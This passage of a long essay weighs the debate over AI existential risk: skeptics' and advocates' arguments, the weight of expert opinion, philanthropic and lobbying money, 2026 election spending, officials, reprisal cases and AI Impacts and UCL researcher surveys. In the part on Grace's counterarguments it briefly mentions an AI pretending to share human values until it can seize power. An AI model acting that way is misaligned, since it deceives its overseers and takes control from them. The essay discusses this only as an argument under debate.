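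The survey also applies different standards to evidence from the past. When skeptics expect AI to develop as gradually as earlier technologies did, the survey objects that AI has no precedent, but it treats recent rapid progress in AI as a reason to expect more. Both inferences use the past to predict the future, though each may be sound.

Many of the survey's replies don't rely on any of these labels. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, argued that people who fear AI wrongly assume that computers have emotions such as aggression. The survey quotes a reply that a heat-seeking missile has no emotions either but still steers toward its target. A reader can follow this reply without knowing whether Shermer is an expert or what he stands to gain.

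### Skepticism as a political tool

In his 2018 paper, Baum asked whether some people voiced doubts about superintelligence for reasons other than wanting to understand it. He called this "politicized skepticism" and based the idea on the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

Baum found little of this in the AI debate. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most did not attack the people they disagreed with. One skeptic, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, had published a quotation comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he apologized. There were some hints of other motives. Some researchers might play down talk of superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding in the 1970s after grand predictions failed. Executives at Google's parent company and Facebook might do so to avoid regulation.

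He was more even-handed than Yampolskiy. He allowed that the skeptics might be right, and that even politicized skepticism might do some good by preventing harmful regulations. He also saw that companies could use alarm politically, voicing concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment.

Baum expected that politicized skepticism about AI could be unusually effective, because many of the people who understand AI best help to build it. It was as if the agronomists who grow tobacco also studied whether it causes cancer. His concern about industry looks prescient now that investors and political groups with a stake in AI have joined the campaign against AI safety. But he also warned that others can use honest doubts for political ends, so a lobbyist's quotation of a skeptic is not evidence of the skeptic's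 motives.

### The long struggle for respect

AI risk advocates have good reason to remember being outsiders. Yampolskiy collected descriptions of their work, including "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious" and "so ludicrous that it defies logic". The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a 2016 report from the London think tank Sapience Project, refers in its subtitle to a "Battle on the Legitimacy of the Debate".

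Around the end of 2022, one advocate told newcomers to effective altruism that only Yudkowsky and a handful of others had seen the problem twenty years earlier. Fifteen years earlier, in this account, small donors supported his institute, which never had enough money. Ten years earlier, even Holden Karnofsky, who later helped direct Moskovitz and Tuna's giving, argued that AI was not a big problem. The advocate concluded that respect and funding had come because those worried about AI had won many hard arguments.

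The history is broadly accurate, but the conclusion is less certain. A field can also grow because its arguments convince a few rich people, who then pay to train others. Converts such as Karnofsky are better evidence than the field's size. He published objections before changing his mind, so he was probably not just following the group.

In the same discussion, a critic who had taken a course on AI safety described the fear of AI as quasi-religious, compared it to the QAnon conspiracy theory, and doubted that argument could change believers' minds. Someone who did not work on AI safety asked for the arguments, but the critic refused to do that work for other people. The person who asked also remarked that people who denied the danger of COVID had often dismissed concern about it as a death cult too. People can make this kind of accusation whether or not the danger is real.

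By 2026 advocates had enough standing to dismiss others in the same way. In June, Katja Grace, who has long studied AI risk, asked whether effective accelerationism was really a movement. She found its founder, Guillaume Verdon, hard to tell "on casual perusal from a normal crank", and gave as an example his company's claim to be developing very energy-efficient computer hardware based on probabilistic processes.

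Starting a strange-sounding hardware company is weak evidence that someone is a crank, because real inventors start them too. Customers will eventually find out whether the chips save energy, but they will learn little from that about whether AI is safe. Yudkowsky might have failed the same test in 2005, when a casual reader would have found a man without a university degree who ran his own institute and warned that machines might end the world.

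Grace's other complaint was fairer because it was about the accelerationists' argument. Those she had seen in interviews said AI would cure diseases and technology had usually been good for people. Most safety advocates agree with both statements, so neither explains why accelerationists aren't worried. She also noticed that some accelerationists hoped AI would replace humanity while others expected it to be unimpressive. But she acknowledged that AI safety also includes both people who want AI to stop and people who want Anthropic to take over the world, and she asked readers to correct her.

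Some readers were harsher than she was, and one called the movement's promoters cranks, hucksters and fools. Others tried to supply the missing argument, Andreessen's point that delay causes deaths if the chance of disaster is negligible. One reader thought many accelerationists were really defenders of open-source software who saw regulation as a power grab. Another complained that Grace had not tried to present the accelerationists' case at its strongest. These replies were more useful than a verdict on Verdon because they showed that the two sides disagree mainly about how likely a disaster is and whether regulation would prevent it.

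### When the experts change their minds

In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky asked when an ordinary person can reasonably think that the experts are wrong. He had thought, for example, that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. He was not an economist, but some economists he trusted had made the same criticism, and he reasoned that central bankers suffered little personally for this kind of mistake. When the bank changed its policy, the economy improved. In general, he advised asking whether the people in charge have good reasons to get the answer right.

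By this test, most AI researchers' lack of concern in the 2000s was weak evidence of safety. They built their careers on programs that worked, and hardly anyone paid them to think about far more capable machines. But the researchers on the 2009 panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and were still skeptical, so ignorance cannot fully explain their doubts.

Appealing to experts became much more attractive to advocates in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI and Yoshua Bengio gave similar warnings. Advocates who had spent years explaining why experts can be wrong could now point out that the most cited experts agreed with them.

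Experts can reasonably change their minds about AI risk. Hinton had expected human-level AI to be decades away, but revised his estimate after seeing what language models could do. He was also warning about a technology he had spent his life developing. An expert who changes his mind because of new evidence, and against his own earlier interests, gives outsiders more information than one who has never examined the question.

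But if experts' worry is evidence of danger, their calm must be evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. Suppose also that leading experts would be worried in 60% of the cases where it is, and in 20% of the cases where it is not. Hearing that the experts are worried should then raise the estimate:

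0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

Hearing that they are calm should lower it:

0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 5%

An advocate who raises a 10% risk estimate to 25% when experts worry, but keeps it at 10% when they are calm, is not treating expert opinion as evidence, because it can raise the estimate but never lower it. Advocates can reasonably give the experts' calm in 2009 less weight than their worry in 2023 if the experts knew more by 2023, but they should still give it some. They would be more convincing if they had said in advance which experts' continued calm would reassure them.

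Hinton made his name by developing neural networks, so he would be a wrong expert on AI safety under Yampolskiy's 2021 categories. LeCun made his name the same way and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. An advocate who counts Hinton and Bengio as authorities has to count LeCun too, though two of the three are still on the worried side. Yampolskiy appealed to consensus and dismissed majority opinion in the same paper, so he cannot explain his inconsistency by pointing to new evidence.

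Skeptics have made the opposite switch. In 2016 Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Since 2023 many skeptics have preferred to ask who funds the experts. That is a fair question, but it was just as fair in 2016, when many of the unworried experts worked for companies building AI.

### Advocates who look for the best objections

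Some advocates have argued against their own side. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) divided the argument for existential risk into three claims and listed gaps in each. The claims are that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that most of those goals will be very bad for people, and that such systems will be able to take control of the future.

One gap concerns how badly AI systems might misunderstand human values. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. For instance, an AI without a dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that leaving out a whole value is like forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. Programs that learn from many photographs hardly ever make that mistake, so a system that learned values from many examples might also come close enough. The important exception,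 she noted, is that a system might only pretend to share human values until it had enough power to ignore them.

In her broadest objection, Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" in the argument about AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power, and can do things that no individual can. The same argument would therefore seem to imply that corporations will destroy humanity. People might answer that corporations consist of human beings, who can restrain them, or that they are not intelligent enough. Grace argues that anyone making the argument about AI then has to mention these differences and show that they are large enough to matter.

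For each gap, Grace described what the world might look like if the gap mattered, which lets readers check some of her objections. In one description, most customers want programs that turn one thing into another, such as a sentence into a picture, and systems that pursue goals remain a small part of the economy. That looks less likely in 2026, as companies compete to build agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Grace concluded that existential risk was a reasonable concern, but she could not see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

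Seven weeks later, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) answered her point by point. Her post's high rating on LessWrong suggests that advocates can welcome serious criticism. But Grace was a respected colleague, and people may accept doubts more easily from a friend. A harder test would be whether advocates would rate the same list as highly if a venture capitalist had written it.

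Funders also offered money for arguments that they were wrong. In September 2022 the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed, published its estimates of AI risk and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change them substantially in either direction. The contest ended when his company FTX collapsed that November. The advocate who recounted the long struggle for respect thought it had produced few good arguments by then. That is weak evidence against the skeptics, since the contest lasted only a few weeks and the person judging the entries already disagreed with them.

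Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna fund, ran a similar contest in 2023. One of its two first prizes, worth $50,000, went to Quintin Pope for an essay against the claim that human evolution shows AI could suddenly outgrow people's control. The foundation therefore paid for criticism of a well-known argument on its own side, though it also chose the judges, and a skeptic might doubt that an argument for closing down the whole field would have won. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in an article warning that AI safety researchers may mistake groupthink for truth.

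## Records of money, public office and reprisals

Anyone can check part of the claim that AI safety is an establishment, because foundations publish their grants, campaign committees disclose their donors, and governments announce their appointments. The answer depends on which measure one uses and which skeptics one compares the advocates with.

### How Weiss-Blatt reached $1 billion

The best-known figure is the $1 billion that David Sacks attributed to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". It came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. In December 2023 she published a guide to the groups working on existential risk, and in a Techdirt article that month, *2023*, she put the movement's funding at half a billion dollars since 2014. She took her data from the websites of effective altruist organizations and from public grant databases.

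Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The other funders were the Survival and Flourishing Fund (financed by Jaan Tallinn), Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants. Weiss-Blatt sensibly left out grants for near-term concerns such as privacy, fairness and disinformation, since including them could have credited the advocates with money that went to their critics.

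A single gift doubled the total. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a donation in Shiba Inu, another cryptocurrency. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, valued the gift at $665.8 million, citing Politico reporting from March 2024. Weiss-Blatt apparently had not known about it when she wrote for Techdirt, because she named Elon Musk as the source of nearly 90% of the institute's funds. In a later post on X, saved in *Test Information Space*, she added $665 million to her earlier figure of $500 million, for about $1.1 billion, and to a second summary's $883 million, for about $1.5 billion. The shorthand for these totals was "over $1 billion".

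This sum adds money that funders had paid out to money that one organization had received. The $500 million consisted of grants over about ten years, or roughly $50 million a year. The $665 million was the paper value of coins that Vitalik Buterin gave to the Future of Life Institute, which is still spending the gift. Buterin expected the institute to get only $10 million to $25 million for the coins because there were so few buyers, but it raised roughly $500 million, according to TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*. He has since criticized the institute for moving into political advocacy. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to the institute's *Finances*. At that rate, the $500 million raised from the coins would last almost eleven years.

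Even so, Sacks's figure was about right by the time he used it in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Adding those to Weiss-Blatt's original half billion gives about $1.02 billion by the end of 2025, not counting Buterin's gift.

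Such totals are easy to inflate by accident. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to an intermediary, which passes $9 million on to researchers. Adding both sets of grants gives $19 million, although only $10 million entered the field. Death Is Bad's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes similar problems faced by a contractor who spent several weeks listing AI safety organizations for the training program MATS. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for example, helps Coefficient Giving administer grants and manages expenses for 26 research groups, but it also works on dangers other than AI. Non-Trivial, an incubator for young researchers, devotes perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort to AI, and it is unclear how much of its budget belongs in a total for AI safety.

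The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reported a much larger number. According to the *New York Post*'s summary of its report, donors centered on Coefficient Giving have already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's account deceptive. The report's own breakdown partly supports that complaint, since it puts donations to candidates, AI safety organizations and groups with undisclosed donors at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare. It directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so the AI safety grants made up about a third of the total.

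### The same money per year

Comparing a ten-year total with a single year's investment would be misleading. The table below puts the main sums on a yearly basis.

| Spender | Purpose | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Future of Life Institute | All activities | $46 million | – |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | AI ethics, broadly defined | – | About $100 million |
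| Meta | Federal lobbying on all subjects | About $26 million | – |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Federal lobbying | About $3 million each | – |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Buildings and equipment, mostly for AI | About $400 billion | Over $600 billion planned |

Other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund, gave AI safety perhaps another $150 million in 2025, for a total of about $500 million. In 2026 they expect to give several hundred million dollars, part of it from the foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

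AI ethics critics have good grounds for saying that AI safety has richer funders. In October 2025, the Ford and MacArthur Foundations and eight others announced Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. That is a fifth of what philanthropists gave AI safety in 2025, and at most a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. The comparison is rough, because Humanity AI is not the only funder of AI ethics, and its money also has to cover education and the arts. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, is $550,000 a year, about one three-hundredth of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving recently approved for a single new alignment organization, Resolution.

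Accelerationists have a weaker case. Four technology companies spent about 800 times as much on buildings and equipment in 2025 as philanthropists spent on AI safety. Most of the companies' money buys chips and data centers and does nothing to persuade people that AI is harmless. The gap is therefore a poor measure of who is winning the argument, though it is a good measure of who decides what gets built.

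Spending on influence is more evenly matched. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group partly funded by Coefficient Giving, has 34 employees and probably spends over $20 million a year, according to Death Is Bad. Meta's lobbying spending is not much higher, but that figure excludes advertising and campaign donations, while the group's budget covers everything it does.

Both sides also pay for attention. Obsolete reports that marketing agencies working for a nonprofit tied to the industry's largest campaign committee offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on people who make videos about AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. All the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel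 had together attracted just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, but a single paid collaboration brought 1.6 million. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI.

### Spending on the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants faster AI development and lighter regulation, began work in August 2025. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the group and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million by the end of the year. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, together about half of the total. The groups still had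 $49.6 million on January 1, so they spent only about $1 million in 2025.

Nearly all the spending came in 2026. WYSU (2026) reported that by June, Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million on dozens of races. Its main opponent is Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs that favor stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February.

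By late June the safety-aligned committees had outspent the "pro-innovation" committees by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to a count by the news outlet Transformer cited in Fortune (2026). But Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of the month, after moving another $20 million to two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The balance also varied by state. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that one of those affiliates accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related committee spending on congressional races in Texas through mid-March.

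Transformer's count, as Fortune reports it, has no separate figure for Innovation Council Action, another industry-affiliated group. Johnston connects the group with *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Sacks has also started his own AI super PAC.

Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates by the summer, of whom 25 had won their primaries and one had lost. Public First Action's candidates had won every race except the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, the only contest up to then in which the two sides had fought over the same seat. Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's AI safety law, lost there in June with Public First Action supporting him and Leading the Future opposing him. High win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a committee can choose candidates who were going to win anyway.

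In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's committees had done poorly and the safety-aligned ones well. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so a skeptic could fairly ask for a second opinion. Party affiliation may also explain part of the difference between the committees' results. Leading the Future said it would support both parties, but its Texas money had gone only to Republicans, whose candidates generally did poorly this year.

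### Anthropic's two roles

Anthropic's $20 million gift equals about 70% of what the safety-aligned committees had spent by late June. So a large part of the movement's political money may come from a company that builds the technology the movement warns about.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, according to a post that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite. Dustin Moskovitz also invested early. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. A 1% stake would have been worth $17.5 billion, about fifty times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

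Some of this wealth may go to AI safety. In August, Pirate Wires (2026) estimated that the shares pledged to charity at OpenAI and Anthropic could be worth well over $100 billion once both companies had gone public. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible large influx of donations, although it does not know how much will come or when. If the money arrives, the salaries of many researchers who study whether Anthropic's models are safe will depend on the company's success.

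Some advocates are uneasy about this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people in AI safety were at real risk of being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from all AI companies, including Anthropic, but Tallinn sits on its board.

The AI safety movement can be described as one of the richest interests in the United States if Anthropic counts as part of it, or as tiny next to the industry if Anthropic counts as an AI company. Both descriptions have some merit, but nobody should switch between them to suit the argument. A skeptic who adds Anthropic's fortune to the safety side cannot also treat the company's warnings as an industry sales pitch, and an advocate who leaves the fortune out should also leave out the $20 million.

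### Who held public office

Each camp except the scaling skeptics has had people in or close to government at some point since 2021.

| From | Person and background | Post | Policy under that government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social harms | Adviser to the head of the US Federal Trade Commission | – |
| 2022 | Alondra Nelson, a sociologist with concerns close to the ethics critics' | Acting head of the White House science office | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, on bias and privacy |
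| 2023 | Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called for slowing the race to "God-like AI" | Chair of the UK's AI taskforce | The first government AI safety institute |
| 2024 | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute | Agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |
| 2025 | David Sacks, a technology investor | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | Repeal of President Biden's AI order |
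| 2025 | Sriram Krishnan, formerly a partner at Andreessen Horowitz | White House senior policy adviser on AI | An action plan to speed up AI development |

Allies of the ethics critics reached public office before the safety researchers did. AI safety also gained influence through junior staff. The Horizon fellowship places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies, and in 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows. A skeptic who complained in 2024 that AI safety had allies in government was correct.

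The complaint was much less accurate after January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and a few months later his administration took the word "safety" out of the AI Safety Institute's name. But the administration lost in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop Senator Ted Cruz's proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Death Is Bad credits Americans for Responsible Innovation with defeating the proposal, but the margin suggests that many people opposed it for their own reasons.

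By 2026 the administration was hostile to the safety movement but also strict with AI companies. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on July 1. An executive order that month set up a "voluntary" arrangement for the government to see leading models before release. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a de facto licensing system. Andreessen had warned against this sort of government control in 2023, though he expected AI companies and frightened activists to bring it about.

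In September the White House shared a Pentagon account's declaration that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", Johnston reports, at about the time Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Three weeks later Trump announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. So in autumn 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies partly sided with the advocates, but the president did not.

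### Five cases of reprisal

Dissenters on both sides say that powerful people have punished them. Five cases come up often, and for each one can ask who acted, what the target lost, how the other party explained itself and what happened next.

Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's AI ethics team in December 2020 when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. The company said the paper had overlooked relevant research. Gebru replied with conditions and wrote that she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet them. Google responded that it accepted her resignation immediately, which she regards as a firing. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and a year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

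In December 2023, Forbes identified Guillaume Verdon as the person behind the anonymous "Beff Jezos" account, partly by having an expert compare recordings of the two voices, and Verdon confirmed it. Forbes argued that the account had become influential enough for the public to have an interest in who ran it. Andreessen and other supporters called the article an attack on a private person. Verdon kept his company and his following.

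Daniel Kokotajlo put about $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-criticism agreement in 2024. Vox made the terms public that May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and had not known about them, and OpenAI then told former employees that it would not take back their shares. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he did not know that he would when he refused to sign.

In 2025, as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the nonprofit Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand that included his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, which gave OpenAI some reason to ask about its funding but much less reason to ask about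 the bill. Tyler Johnston's Midas Project had taken no part in the lawsuit. He said insurers refused to cover his group after the subpoena. This episode gives Johnston a personal grievance against the industry he investigated in his 2026 analysis of the backlash.

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to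 reconsider. The dispute was over military uses of present systems, so it is evidence that the government will punish an AI company for setting limits, but not that it punishes people for warning about extinction.

AI companies acted in three of these five cases, a magazine in one and the Pentagon in one. Gebru and Kokotajlo disagree about which dangers of AI matter most, yet both suffered or risked a penalty for criticizing an employer that sold language models. No AI safety organization was responsible for any of the cases, which counts somewhat against the idea that a safety establishment silences its critics. This evidence is limited because the cases are famous ones, not a random sample. A foundation could reject a critic's grant application, or a research group could ignore a skeptical applicant, without leaving anything for a journalist to find.

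## Surveys of AI researchers and the public

A side can have money and allies in government and still be outnumbered. In 2016, when Oren Etzioni argued that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat, the research group AI Impacts was asking 352 of them what would happen if someone built machines that outperformed people at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Half the respondents also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. Etzioni and Yudkowsky could each have cited one of these results in support of their views.

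### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run its survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, posted in September 2026, presents the latest results. All the respondents had published at leading AI venues. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% reportedly wanted safety research to have more priority. Scott Alexander cited the first result against the corporate-plot theory. AI Impacts describes this survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which is puzzling because its own 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents.

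The answers were about two years old when published. They predate the AI cyberattacks and the executives' calls for a slowdown in 2026, so they are evidence of what the field thought in 2024.

Grace keeps the survey questions almost identical across editions. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while support for safety research grew. In 2016, 47% of researchers wanted it to have higher priority. The figure was 68% in a separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and, as DailyAI reported, about 70% in AI Impacts' 2023 edition. But the 2021 survey defined AI safety broadly, as work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so an AI ethics critic or a scaling skeptic could want more of it without fearing extinction.

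The wording of the extinction question matters too. In 2023 Grace's team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* sets out:

| What the respondent estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |

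Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. Yet the more specific question got a higher number, although nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. The "over half" of 2024 may therefore be a clear rise or hardly any rise, depending on which wording one compares it with.

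Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect in 2023, in a study connected with a forecasting tournament. Some of their respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this only once, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't. This is somewhat reassuring, though worried people are also more likely to have thought about the subject. It seems safest to read "5%" as "a real possibility" and disregard the exact number.

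### Objections to the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints about the survey's 2023 edition. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer them because he thought many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

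Dietterich is right about the assumption in some questions, but none of the three extinction questions contains it, and their medians are at least as high. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. Grace says it is unclear what disasters respondents had in mind, and that many may not have meant literal extinction. The answers therefore did not fully support headlines about a 5% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity".

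Other critics questioned who answers such surveys. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she seldom does extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that junior people and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, which she called the top venues in that field. The dispute is partly about who counts as an AI researcher, which a higher response rate would not settle.

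In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at any of six venues, and 15% answered. It offered many of them $50, sent repeated reminders, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so hardly anyone quit over the extinction questions. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and so are unlikely to have taken part out of fear, also gave a median of 5%.

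These checks cover only the 2023 survey. Grace mentions tens of thousands of people who did not respond in 2024, which suggests a response rate of about 7% or less, roughly half the 2023 rate. The 2024 sample could be just as representative, but the 2023 checks cannot establish that.

Self-selection can heavily skew survey results when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50% to nearly the same question before the talks began. The two-year gap and slightly different wording may explain some of the difference, but people who attend an event on this topic are probably not representative of any wider group. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague to avoid this kind of self-selection.

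Paul Christiano, the safety researcher, tried putting a number on the problem in a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Suppose worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others. The 40% who gave at least a 10% chance would then represent only about 20% of the field. He thought so large an effect implausible for a survey presented as being about AI progress. For 2024, if exactly half the respondents gave at least 10%, the same assumption would bring the true share down to a quarter:

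3 × 25% / (3 × 25% + 75%) = 50%

Even after this pessimistic correction, one in four researchers sees a substantial chance of catastrophe, though the correction would turn the advocates' majority into a minority.

The last complaint was that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should set the agenda for AI. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces against the case for extinction risk from AI. She has since added that money for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias. Her point about easy funding is weak, since a critic would say the money is easy to find because the funders like the results. Still, readers do not have to take much on trust,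 because the group has published its questions and the code for a reanalysis of the 2023 data.

### The same profession, asked something else

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London criticized AI Impacts for treating researchers as people with special insight into the future. For their own survey, they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words. Of the 4,260 replies analyzed, only 3% named existential risk.

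The 3% figure does not conflict with the AI Impacts result, though skeptics can quote it against AI Impacts. A researcher may worry most about something else and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. No single worry was common in the London survey. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, and bias, which is central to the work of many AI ethics critics, got 4.5%. Anyone who takes the 3% as evidence that researchers don't take extinction seriously would have to conclude much the same about bias.

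The totals also depend on how the coders split the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam adds up malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use to reach nearly 25%, and contrasts this with the 3% in the headline. Karanam acknowledges that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The answers about existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment add up to at most 12%, which is about half of the misuse total but four times the 3%.

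Grace has criticized the London team in turn, comparing its 4% response rate with her 15%. The comparison is slightly unfair because her figure includes everyone who entered any answer, while the London figure includes only the replies the team kept for analysis. Counting only people who finished, the rates were about 14% for her 2023 survey and about 5% for the London team's, so hers was still considerably higher.

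Each team's choice of question suited its outlook. AI Impacts, which studies existential risk, asked researchers to estimate its probability. The London team, who think researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, asked about their top worries, and a small chance of a huge disaster will rarely come first in the answers. Both questions are legitimate, but a reader who knows the answers to only one will have a skewed view of what AI researchers think.

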